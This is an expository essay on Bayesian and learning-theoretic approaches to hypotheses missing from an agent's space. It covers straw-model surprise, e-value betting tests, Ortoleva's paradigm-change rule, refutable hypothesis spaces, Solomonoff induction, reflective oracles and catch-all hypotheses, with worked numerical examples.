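Many Bayesians object to testing a whole hypothesis space. Gelman and Shalizi quote Mark Schervish, who wrote in a textbook that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". Schervish reasons that if the space contains every distribution the agent is willing to consider, rejecting it means giving up on probability models altogether. If the agent is willing to consider others, it should add them and compute a posterior over the larger space. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list all the distributions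 that might be correct.

The objection is partly right, because a check requires some idea of what might be wrong. Someone counts switches because they suspect that the tosses might come in streaks, and Gelman and Shalizi advise choosing features that are sensitive to particular errors. But a suspicion of streaks is much less than a hypothesis, because it assigns no probabilities to data and needs no prior. An agent can therefore have the suspicion long before it has a theory to add to the list.

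### A rival that nobody believes

An agent can also test its model by comparing it with a rival that it doesn't take seriously as a theory. In *Conflict and Surprise*, Laskey (1991) proposed this for expert systems, programs that reason with probabilities obtained from human specialists. Such a program might assign a high probability to the wrong diagnosis when a patient's disease is not in its model. Ideally, it would compare its model with a fuller one that covers the missing cases, but the designers left those cases out to avoid the work of modelling them. Laskey instead suggested comparing it with a "straw model", which is easy to compute and likely to fit better than the real model when the real model's assumptions fail.

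One straw model, which she took from earlier work by Finn Jensen and colleagues, treats all the pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose a program knows two equally common diseases. The first causes fever in 95 percent of patients, a cough in 95 percent, a rash in 5 percent and joint pain in 5 percent. The second reverses these percentages. If a patient has all four symptoms, the program's posterior is still 50 percent for each disease, even though its model gave this combination a probability of only 0.0023. The straw model assigns each symptom its overall frequency of one half, so it gave the combination a probability of 0.0625. That is about 28 times as high, so the patient may have a third disease.

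Laskey measures surprise by the logarithm of this ratio:

surprise = log₂ (P_straw(evidence) / P_model(evidence))

She proves that if the program's model is correct, the surprise exceeds K with probability less than 1 in 2^K. The surprise exceeds K when the straw model gives the evidence more than 2^K times the probability that the real model does. The straw model's probabilities for all such evidence sum to at most 1, so the real model's sum to less than 1 in 2^K. A ratio as high as 28 therefore turns up in fewer than 4 percent of patients if the model is right. The bound holds only if the designer chooses the straw model before seeing the evidence.

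Evidence can be surprising even when the model is right, for example when a patient has a rare disease that the model includes. Laskey suggests looking for another symptom that this disease would cause. If the patient has that symptom, the surprise should usually fall.

A year later Laskey (1992), in *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that the earlier proposal gave no guidance on choosing a straw model. Her new test needs no straw model, but it requires many cases. For each case, the program records the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to what happened. It compares the average of these scores with the average that the model predicts, and divides the difference by its standard error. Suppose the model gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, and 60 of 100 tosses land heads. The predicted average is −0.50, the actual one is −0.78, and the gap is about four standard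 errors, so the program should treat its model as suspect. The test cannot detect every wrong model. For example, it can never reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because that hypothesis gives every toss the same score.

The statistic can also fail to reveal that the model lacks a connection between variables if the designers estimated the model's probabilities from the data. Laskey therefore calculates it separately for subsets of the cases, such as all patients with a fever. If the scores in that subset are abnormal, the model probably lacks a link between fever and some other variable, and the program can begin its search for a better model there. In a model with many variables, some subsets will look suspicious by chance, so she treats abnormal scores only as a guide. She did not try either method on real data in these papers.

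### Betting against a whole class

A learning agent will want to check its theories repeatedly, but repetition makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. If the agent tests a true hypothesis at the 5 percent level after every observation and stops at the first failure, its chance of rejecting the hypothesis is well above 5 percent. The agent can avoid this problem by using a rival that bets against the hypothesis.

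Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a challenger gives heads a probability of 0.8 on each toss. The agent tracks the ratio of the challenger's probability for the data to the fair hypothesis's probability for the same data. Each head multiplies this ratio by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the ratio is 16.8 after six heads in a row and 26.8 after seven. If the coin is fair, the ratio does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the ratio after every toss and reject the fair hypothesis once it reaches 20, which in this run happens at the seventh head. The agent's posterior for the fair hypothesis stays at 1 throughout, because it has no other hypothesis.

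The challenger does not have to be right, and it can change its bets as it learns. A challenger that always bets 0.8 on heads will do badly against a coin that favours tails. An adaptive challenger could instead give heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). It passes 20 after eight heads in a row, one toss later than the fixed challenger, but it also passes 20 after eight tails in a row.

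*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) extends the method to a whole class of hypotheses. At each step, the agent divides the challenger's probability for the data by the probability under whichever hypothesis in the class best fits the data seen so far. If the true hypothesis is in the class, the best-fitting one fits at least as well, so the ratio is never higher than it would be against the true hypothesis alone, and the 1 in 20 limit still holds.

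For the agent with a fair and a heads-biased hypothesis, the adaptive challenger can refute both at once after eight tails in a row. It needs 29 heads in a row to do the same, because the heads-biased hypothesis predicts a run of heads fairly well.

What the test can detect depends on the challenger. Suppose the class contains all possible biases, and the coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. A challenger that learns only the share of heads will not detect the pattern, but one that gives a probability of 0.9 to each toss repeating the previous result pushes the ratio past 20 at the fourth tail. Wasserman and colleagues prove a related result for classes in which every mixture of two members is also a member. If the truth lies outside such a class and the challenger comes from inside it, the member closest to the truth, if there is one, has at least a 95 percent chance of surviving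 the fixed-sample version of the test. Comparing the theories with one another can thus again hide a failure they share. An agent that does not know which fault to expect can run several challengers from outside the class and average their ratios, and the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. Wasserman and colleagues simulated 200 measurements and tested whether they came from one bell-shaped distribution or a mixture of two. They used the fixed-sample version, which chooses the challenger on half the data and scores it on the other half. They set the limit on false rejections at 10 percent, and the test made almost none. It detected the mixture reasonably often once the two centres were more than two standard deviations apart. A standard simulation-based test was more sensitive, but nobody has proved that it keeps false rejections below the chosen limit. *Hypothesis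 testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example where the classical likelihood ratio test is also available, and the classical test is the most sensitive there. The betting approach is most useful when no other valid test exists, or when the agent cannot say in advance when it will stop collecting data.

### Abandoning a prior after a surprise

A failed test gives an agent reason to stop trusting its theories but doesn't determine what it should believe instead. The economist Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, offers a rule for both decisions. His agent has a set of possible priors and a second-order belief, which assigns each one a probability. It acts on the most probable prior alone. If that prior gave a new piece of information a probability above a threshold ε, the agent conditionalizes on the information as usual. Otherwise it updates its second-order belief by Bayes'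 rule, adopts the prior that is now most probable and conditionalizes that prior on the information.

Suppose an investor has three economic models, and her threshold is 0.05:

| Model | Second-order probability | Probability of a crash | Second-order probability after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fragile | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Turbulent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

She begins with the calm model. That model gives a crash a probability below her threshold, so when one happens she switches to the fragile model. If the calm model had given the crash a probability of 0.06, she would have kept that model, even though the fragile model would still have been the most probable after the update. A standard Bayesian with the same second-order beliefs would have averaged the three models and given a crash a probability of 0.116. Ortoleva thinks his agent is more realistic,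 because working out the predictions of every model takes a lot of work.

Ortoleva derives the threshold from the agent's choices, since the theory doesn't prescribe one. If the investor departs from Bayes' rule after news to which she gave a probability of 0.05 or less, and follows it after news to which she gave 0.08 or more, then any threshold from 0.05 up to 0.08 describes her equally well, and he takes the smallest. He proves that an agent behaves as if it followed the threshold rule if and only if its choices satisfy certain axioms. Most are standard, but a new one forbids circular reactions to news. If learning A would make the agent sure of B, learning B would make it sure of C, and learning C would make it sure of A, then it must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. An agent with a threshold of zero follows Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies, and also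 knows what to do after an event it had considered impossible.

Detailed evidence is always improbable, so a fixed threshold has the weakness that Laskey and others tried to avoid. If the agent learns the results of ten tosses of a supposedly fair coin all at once, a threshold of 0.05 would make it reconsider its prior whatever the sequence, although it might choose the same prior again.

The agent must also have replacement theories ready. Ortoleva requires that, for every event the agent could learn about, at least one prior in reserve gives that event a probability above zero. His agent can therefore switch only to theories it has already conceived, so the rule could not have led a physicist from Newton's theory to general relativity.

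Departing from Bayes' rule exposes an agent to Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the losses are small if the agent rarely abandons its model. But *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayesian updating when the truth is missing from the agent's hypothesis space.

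### Machines that can refute a hypothesis space

With error-free data, a learner can sometimes prove that its whole hypothesis space is wrong. Gold's learner goes through a list and conjectures the first hypothesis that fits the data. If the list were infinite and the truth were not on it, the learner would search forever. Mukouchi and Arikawa (1993), in *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces*, asked when a learner could know that it should stop searching.

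In this setting, the truth is an unknown set. Each hypothesis is also a set, and a program can decide whether any given item belongs to it. The learner receives items one by one, each labeled as inside or outside the true set, and every item eventually appears. To be able to refute the hypothesis space, the learner must succeed whether or not the space contains the true set. If it does, the learner must settle permanently on a correct hypothesis after changing its hypothesis finitely many times. If it doesn't, the learner must announce after finitely many items that no hypothesis in the space is correct, and stop.

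Mukouchi and Arikawa prove that such a learner exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, for every set outside the space, some finite collection of labelled items must fit no hypothesis in the space. Second, a program must be able to decide, for any finite collection, whether some hypothesis fits it. The first condition means that the claim "the truth is one of these" is refutable in Genin and Kelly's topological sense. The second ensures that the learner can recognize the refutation.

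A smaller hypothesis space is not always easier to refute. If the hypotheses are all the sets with at most two members, the learner can refute them all as soon as a third member appears. But if they are only the sets with exactly two members, and the true set contains just the number 7, the learner can never refute them all, because a second member could always turn up later. Learners that see only members of the true set, and no non-members, are much more limited. They can refute a space only if every set in it is finite.

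In *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably*, Jain, Kinber and colleagues study learners that can retract a refutation. For example, suppose every hypothesis in a space describes a sequence of finitely many positive numbers followed by zeros forever. If the zeros never come, no finite part of the sequence rules out the whole space. A learner that can retract can say "none of these" until it sees a zero, then conjecture that the zeros will continue, and return to "none of these" if they don't. Its final answer is always right, but it may never know that the answer is final. Jain and colleagues prove that learners can handle strictly more spaces when they are allowed to retract.

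All these learners depend on correct labels, since one wrong label could make them reject a space that contains the truth. *Refutably Probably Approximately Correct Learning* relaxes the goal so that the learner must reject the space with high probability if no hypothesis in it is even approximately right. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

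Mukouchi and Arikawa's main theorem shows that a refutable space can be quite rich. The theorem covers sets of strings defined by if-then rules whose conditions are never longer, in total, than their conclusion. For any number n, a learner can refute the space of all theories with at most n such rules. The learner tests theories with one rule first, then those with two, and so on. At each stage it needs to consider only rules whose conclusions are no longer than the longest string seen so far from the true set, which leaves finitely many theories. It can ignore rules with longer conclusions because a theory containing one would explain the strings seen so far just as well without it, and the learner has already refuted every theory with fewer rules.

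The limit on the number of rules is essential because without it, a theory could fit any finite data by listing every member seen so far, one rule for each. Likewise, if a hypothesis space includes all finite sets, some hypothesis in it will always fit the finite data seen so far. Every finite set is computable, so a learner that held every computable hypothesis could never refute its hypothesis space in this way.

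## Could an agent hold every theory from the start?

A learner that held every computable hypothesis from the start would never have to add one. Ray Solomonoff described such a learner in 1964. Supporters of his method, Solomonoff induction, argue that it removes the problem of new theories. The main difficulty is that no computer can run it.

### Programs as hypotheses

The agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones and has to predict what comes next. Such a sequence can encode other kinds of data. Each hypothesis is a computer program. Some programs print a single sequence, such as 01 repeated forever. Others compute probabilities, such as a 0.2 chance that each symbol is a one. The agent's list of hypotheses contains every program of either kind, so it already includes general relativity and any future theory precise enough for a computer to derive its predictions.

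The agent can't treat infinitely many theories as equally probable, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than 1. Solomonoff's prior therefore favours short programs. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of zeros and ones and no program is the beginning of another. If the shortest program for hypothesis H has K(H) bits, then

prior weight of H = 2^(−K(H))

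A hypothesis H has a weight of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for H. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight. The weight is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Since no program is the beginning of another, a series of tosses can begin with at most one program, so the weights sum to at most 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the prior as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the data and Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

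The agent predicts with a weighted average of all the hypotheses, called a mixture. It gives data x the probability

M(x) = sum over all H of 2^(−K(H)) × P(x | H)

To forecast the next symbol, it divides M(x followed by that symbol) by M(x). This is ordinary conditionalization with a very long list.

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(H)) × P(x | H)

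This property is called dominance, and it limits how much worse than H the agent can predict. Suppose a predictor loses one bit whenever it gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that appeared, two bits for 1/4, and so on. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the agent's total loss is at most K(H) bits more than H's. If H has a 100-bit program, the agent loses at most 100 bits more than H, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it.

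If a 100-bit program generates the sequence exactly, the probabilities that the agent gives to the wrong next symbol add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, over the infinite future, so they must shrink towards zero. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound, on squared errors, for sequences generated by a computable probabilistic hypothesis.

The mixture also includes theories in which a pattern suddenly breaks. The agent gives a zero a tiny probability after either 982,093 or 1,000,000 ones, but the probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 because "a million ones, then zeros" has a shorter program than "982,093 ones, then zeros".

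### A newcomer that was always there

Unlike the agent with two coin hypotheses, an agent with a universal hypothesis space gives a tails-biased coin some probability from the start. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that such a space solves both the problem of new theories and the problem of old evidence. The prior of general relativity is 2^(−K), whether or not anyone has measured Mercury's orbit. A physicist who thinks of the theory in 1915 can give it that prior and multiply by the likelihood of all the data so far, including Mercury's orbit. The physicist can do the same for Newton's theory, and so doesn't need to choose a year when physicists were still unsure about the anomaly.

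Rathmanner and Hutter call the problem of new hypotheses "formally solved". They accept that anyone approximating the method will work with only some of the hypotheses. Someone who later thinks of another gives it its universal prior and scores it as though it had been there from the beginning. This is the same as starting again with a longer list, except that the prior comes from a formula rather than the agent's judgement.

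The formula is most useful against theories built to fit the data. Suppose the agent has recorded 100 tosses of a fair coin. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this record a probability of 2^(−100). Under a rival theory that contains a copy of the record, the first 100 tosses had to come out that way, and the coin is fair afterward. This theory gives the record a probability of 1, which is 2^100 (about 10^30) times as high.

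But the rival's program has to contain the record, and random records can hardly ever be compressed. At most one in 1,024 of all 100-bit sequences has a program of 90 bits or fewer. The copying program is therefore about 100 bits longer than the program for a fair coin:

| Theory | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2^(−K) | 2^(−100) | 2^(−K−100) |
| Copied record, then fair coin | about 2^(−K−100) | 1 | about 2^(−K−100) |

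Copying gains a factor of 2^100 in likelihood but loses slightly more than that in the prior, because the program must contain the record, an instruction to copy it, and a way to mark where it ends. A theory that describes a real pattern does much better. If the 100 symbols were the first binary digits of π, and a program to compute them took 40 bits more than the program for a fair coin, that theory's posterior probability would be 2^60 times the fair coin's.

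The same penalty helps the agent that looked at ten tosses of a fair coin and then added the hypothesis that this exact sequence had been inevitable. When the agent gave the new hypothesis a prior of 0.1, it was certain to delete the true one. If it divides that prior by 2^10 for the ten copied symbols, the fair-coin hypothesis remains 4.5 times as probable as the new one.

The size of the penalty depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large. A language with a very short instruction for printing these particular 100 symbols would make the copying theory simple. The agent therefore has to choose its language before it sees the data, and nothing in the theory identifies the right one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement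 Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make an agent that acts on such forecasts misbehave drastically.

### Facts the agent could have calculated

The simplicity penalty works because each random symbol that a theory copies adds about one bit to its program. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that this is not true of mathematical facts. Mathematicians often test a conjecture, such as a statistical law for how often prime numbers occur, against a long list of computed values. Suppose someone offers a rival "theory of primes" whose program secretly contains a standard method for calculating them. The program reproduces the list perfectly and is only a few lines long, whether the list has a hundred primes or a billion. As the list gets longer, the rival's advantage in likelihood over the statistical law keeps growing while its penalty stays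 the same.

Mathematicians would call this cheating, even though the program predicts primes correctly. They wanted the values as evidence for a deeper regularity, and the prior does not distinguish a regularity from a calculation. Solomonoff's agent does not need such evidence, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to guess what a definition implies, as human mathematicians do. Another safeguard is to give a new theory no credit for facts already known, but then general relativity would get no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

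Paul Christiano found a related puzzle, the "paradox of ignorance", while working on an algorithm that lets a reasoner with limited computing power assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and update them on observations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) describes the algorithm.

Two agents each give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The weaker agent cannot do the arithmetic, and thinks that if the general claim is false, each case has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. It looks up the first ten cases and finds that they all hold, so its probability for the general claim rises to 0.99. The stronger agent worked out those ten cases in advance and built them into its prior with probability 1, so looking them up leaves its probability for the general claim at 0.1. To learn anything, it has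 to check larger numbers, which takes more work.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues in *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* that the stronger agent may be right to stay unconvinced. It knows other reasons why the ten cases hold, so it has less need for the general claim to explain them. One reply is that this is right if the reasons have something in common that applies only to small numbers. But if the agent has only ten separate calculations, it can't explain why all ten came out the same way, so it should become more confident in the general claim.

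Another reply notes that the stronger agent's prior isn't what the weaker agent would have after learning the ten cases, since learning them would have taken it to 0.99. The stronger agent has the same facts but doesn't treat them as evidence. The example still shows that a more accurate prior can lead to a less accurate posterior. If the general claim is true, the stronger agent starts at least as close to the truth as the weaker agent on all eleven statements, but ends up much further from it on the general claim.

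This is a difficulty for Hutter's solution, which scores every theory on all the data from the beginning and so requires that the agent did not know the data at the start. The agent never had to predict facts that were built into its prior, so no theory can be credited with predicting them.

### Why no computer can run it

The mixture as described so far needs a list of all computable probability hypotheses, and no program can produce one. Some programs never give an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always identify them. Nor can any other method list all the programs that always answer and no others. Suppose a program could list every computable function that returns a whole number for every whole number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so the list would be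 missing it. A similar argument applies to probability hypotheses.

Leonid Levin avoided this obstacle around 1970 by admitting the programs that get stuck. If a program may stop producing output after some sequence, the probabilities of that sequence's two continuations can sum to less than the probability of the sequence. An assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Levin's larger class contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, which means the program prints estimates that rise towards the true value but need not indicate how close they are. A program can list this class, and the mixture over the class is also a member, so the class contains a hypothesis that dominates all the others.

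To forecast the next symbol, the agent must divide one of these values by another. Its estimates of both keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down. The ratio converges, but the agent can never tell how close it is to the limit. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate these forecasts even from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence of ones, inserting a zero each time the program confirms that the agent's forecast for another one exceeds 0.5. This would keep happening, because the agent eventually learns any run of ones. The agent would therefore make the same mistake forever on a computable sequence, although it is supposed to learn every such sequence.

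The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more general argument in 1963, directed at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for inductive reasoning. It shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern:

1. Take any computable predictor and calculate the probability it gives to the first symbol being a one.
2. If that probability is above 0.5, make the first symbol a zero. Otherwise make it a one.
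3. Show the predictor this symbol, calculate its next forecast and choose the second symbol in the same way.
4. Continue forever.

These steps form a program, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the symbol that appears a probability above 0.5, so it loses at least one bit on each symbol, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

The adaptive challenger from the previous section, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), is easy to defeat. Its first forecast is 0.5, so the coin lands heads. The next is 0.67, so the coin lands tails, and the forecast returns to 0.5. The coin keeps alternating between heads and tails, and the challenger never learns the pattern. A predictor that looks for alternation would learn this sequence but would fail on one built the same way from its own forecasts.

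Greater computing power does not remove the conflict. Suppose the predictor could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will run forever. Programs that consult the same oracle can then generate new patterns, and Putnam's steps produce one the predictor cannot learn. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies at every level of the standard hierarchy of such devices.

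Hutter, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), regards the theory as a gold standard for practical algorithms to approximate. Any practical version has to stop calculating and use the forecast it has. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), combines this problem with the theory's dependence on a programming language. Supporters cannot answer both that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run and that approximations make the method usable, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original.

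Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable language and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives no reason to prefer one practical method over another.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Putnam's construction consults a predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A reflective oracle is designed to withstand this. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the version for prediction. A program with access to random bits can query the oracle about whether some program, after a given history, outputs a one with probability greater than p. That second program may use the same oracle, and may even be the program making the query.

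Suppose a contrary program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a one is above 0.5. It outputs a zero if the answer is yes and a one if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold in the query, but it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it returns yes half the time, the program outputs a one half the time. The probability is then exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

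The oracle also assigns the missing probability of programs that get stuck to one symbol or the other, so each program defines a proper probability hypothesis. Kusum uses an earlier construction to show that the resulting class contains a predictor that dominates every member and whose forecasts any program with the oracle can compute to any desired accuracy. The class also contains a program that tries Putnam's trick on this predictor. Because the predictor dominates that program, it must learn to predict it, which is possible only if the forecasts settle at 0.5 and the program's choices become more and more like fair coin tosses.

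So an agent of this kind can have theories about other agents as sophisticated as itself. Ordinary Bayesian agents struggle with this, because a predictor of all the agents in a class usually falls outside that class. Leike uses reflective oracles to build a class in which agents learn to predict one another. Kusum also proves that the best predictor can learn from theories that constrain only some of the symbols.

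However, a reflective oracle cannot be computable. If it were, the best predictor would be a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern, which Putnam ruled out. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers but cannot determine how close they are. The forecasts of Solomonoff's original agent were also only limit-computable. Unlike that agent, the best predictor with access to a reflective oracle needs no more computing power than the hypotheses it is compared with.

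### Does this describe theory change?

An agent using Solomonoff induction never introduces a theory, because it assumes that no new ones will ever arise. Hutter concludes that updating the class of hypotheses is unnecessary, "at least theoretically". The agent never removes a theory either, because it has no shortage of memory. It is the ideal agent of the first section, taken literally.

Even this agent can lack the true theory, since nature might not follow a computable rule, as the statistician Mark Schervish pointed out. The agent still has some protection, because dominance holds on every sequence. For example, if no program can compute a coin's bias, Solomonoff's agent will still never fall more than a fixed number of bits behind the adaptive challenger, which learns the bias from the tosses.

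The framework gives a scientist who thinks of new theories a rule for setting the priors of those theories. Using this rule is better than choosing a prior after seeing the data, provided the scientist chose the programming language beforehand. But the rule is hard to apply. Writing a program for general relativity shows only that K is no larger than the length of that program. A shorter program may exist, and no algorithm can always find the shortest one.

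The rule also applies only once somebody has thought of the theory. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, too many to try one by one, and the prior's only guidance for the search is to start with the short ones. Scoring a new theory on all past data gives it the posterior it would have had if the agent had included it from the start, but doesn't change the forecasts the agent already made without it. An agent that thinks of the right theory after a thousand observations may already have lost far more than K bits, so the dominance bound does not apply to it.

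Sterkenburg thinks the theory's practical advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He thinks people who design learning methods would do better to study the assumptions that every computable learner has to make.

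## Can an agent reserve probability for theories nobody has thought of?

An agent that can't hold every theory can list the ones it knows and add a final entry, "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. It is true exactly when every theory on the list is false, so the agent can give it a probability without knowing what the missing theories are. When somebody thinks of a new theory, the agent can take that theory's prior from the catch-all's probability.

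### Serious proposals only

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony worked out this idea in a 1970 essay, as part of a view he called tempered personalism. Personalists hold that probabilities express a person's own degrees of belief, which need only obey the laws of probability. Shimony added a constraint, the tempering condition. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he says that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation.

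Suppose an investigator plans to toss a coin twenty times, and each toss doubles the odds of a new hypothesis, on average, if it is true. The hypothesis needs about seven tosses to reach even odds if its prior is 0.01, but about a hundred if its prior is 10^(−30). Twenty tosses would be far too few in the second case, so the investigator would have effectively rejected the hypothesis before starting.

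Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, note that Shimony traced part of his approach to Putnam. The agent starts with the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, rather than trying for the widest possible list, and adds others as they come up.

Teller objected that Shimony had not explained what "seriously proposed" means, and that only experience could show whether such hypotheses are more likely than others to be near the truth. Shimony replied that a proposal is serious if someone makes it in circumstances that have led to good guesses in the past, such as long immersion in a subject. He did not want to restrict the class to people with credentials, and he expected the criteria to change as scientists learned more about how inquiry succeeds. He largely accepted Teller's second point, but thought experience alone could not justify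 the condition, because any conclusion about which hypotheses tend to be true goes far beyond the data. He also argued that people who want systematic knowledge have nothing to gain from distrusting their own ability to guess well.

Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* explains how Shimony used the same kind of experience to set priors. Serious hypotheses sometimes succeed, so their priors should not be negligible. But science is difficult, and the right theory has often been one nobody had yet thought of, so the known hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

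### The missing likelihood

To update the catch-all's probability by Bayes' theorem, the agent needs the catch-all's likelihood. If the agent's list contains a fair coin and a heads-biased coin, the catch-all covers coins with any other bias, coins that land in streaks, and coins that somebody swaps halfway through. Some of these possibilities make the observed tosses certain and others make them impossible. The catch-all's likelihood would be a weighted average of the likelihoods under all these possibilities, but the agent has no weights because it has not thought of most of the possibilities.

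Salmon calls this likelihood "totally intractable". In the nineteenth century, physicists compared the particle and wave theories of light. To work out how probable an optical experiment's result was if both theories were false, they would have had to guess the future history of physics.

The gap affects every theory on the list. Suppose an agent gives theory A a prior of 0.5, theory B a prior of 0.3 and the catch-all the remaining 0.2. The data so far have likelihood 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. If x is the unknown likelihood under the catch-all, then

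P(A | data) = 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × x)

This is 0.45 if x is 0 and 0.02 if x is 1. The catch-all's own posterior could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

Salmon's solution is to compare theories only with one another. The denominator is the same for A and B, so it cancels when the agent divides one posterior by the other. The ratio of A's posterior to B's is 0.005 to 0.006, or 5 to 6, whatever x is. Salmon thinks this is enough for science, because he agrees with Kuhn that scientists never completely abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it.

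Yet Salmon's own history of optics shows that the ratio of two theories can hide a weakness shared by both. In 1831 David Brewster, who favoured the particle theory, drew attention to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. He could not see how, on the wave theory, a gas would block waves of one precise length but let through waves of almost the same length. The particle theory could not explain the lines either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong, since these lines belong to a group of phenomena that later helped to overthrow classical physics. A physicist who looked only at the ratio would have missed this, and would have needed a test of both theories together, such as a posterior predictive check or a bet against the whole class, to notice it.

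### Dividing the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn Shimony's idea into a formal system called open-minded Bayesianism. They begin with the set of all probability assignments to the possible observations. Each named theory is a part of this set, often a single assignment, and the catch-all is everything left over. The agent puts no weights on the assignments inside the catch-all, so the catch-all's likelihood is a set of possible values instead of one number.

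When somebody proposes a new theory N, the agent divides the old catch-all into N and a smaller catch-all. The prior divides in the same way:

old catch-all's prior = N's prior + new catch-all's prior

Earman called this "shaving off" a theory from the catch-all. The agent assigns N's prior retroactively, as the share N would have had before any of the data came in, and then applies Bayes' theorem to all the data. If N takes 0.05 of the 0.2 in the example and gives the past data a likelihood of 0.4, its prior times its likelihood is 0.02. The corresponding products for A and B are still 0.005 and 0.006. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.031, gives the posteriors among the named theories:

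| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior before N | Posterior if N takes 0.05 | Posterior if N takes 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| N | 0.05 or 0.005 | 0.4 | none | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 6 in every column. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second update rule to Bayesian theory, which introduces a new possibility and keeps the ratios among the existing ones. Conditionalization, the first rule, also keeps the ratios among the possibilities it doesn't remove. Whether old beliefs should always keep their proportions as awareness grows is a wider question.

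The posteriors in the table assume that one of the named theories is true. The new catch-all still has a prior of 0.15 and no known likelihood, so the unconditional probability of N could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.65. But the agent now knows that the old catch-all's overall likelihood was at least 0.1, because a quarter of it gave the data a likelihood of 0.4. So the unconditional probability of A, which could have been as high as 0.45 before N appeared, can't be above 0.16.

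### Vocal, silent and hybrid agents

Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with Shimony that there is no sensible way to choose a definite prior, such as 0.2, for the catch-all, because people judge a theory's plausibility by its content and the catch-all has none. They do not recommend assigning one, and they describe two ways of doing without a definite prior.

A vocal agent writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols and carries them through every calculation. It can't calculate a number for any posterior, but it can compare two named theories because the symbols cancel in the ratio of their posteriors.

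A silent agent leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on at least one of the named theories being true. When it adds a new theory, it assigns that theory a posterior directly and scales down the others so that the total remains 1. In the example, a silent agent could give N a posterior of 0.65 and multiply the posteriors of A and B by 0.35, which would reproduce the table. But it could equally well give N 0.9 or 0.01. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that this is too much freedom, because the old evidence may then have no effect on N's posterior.

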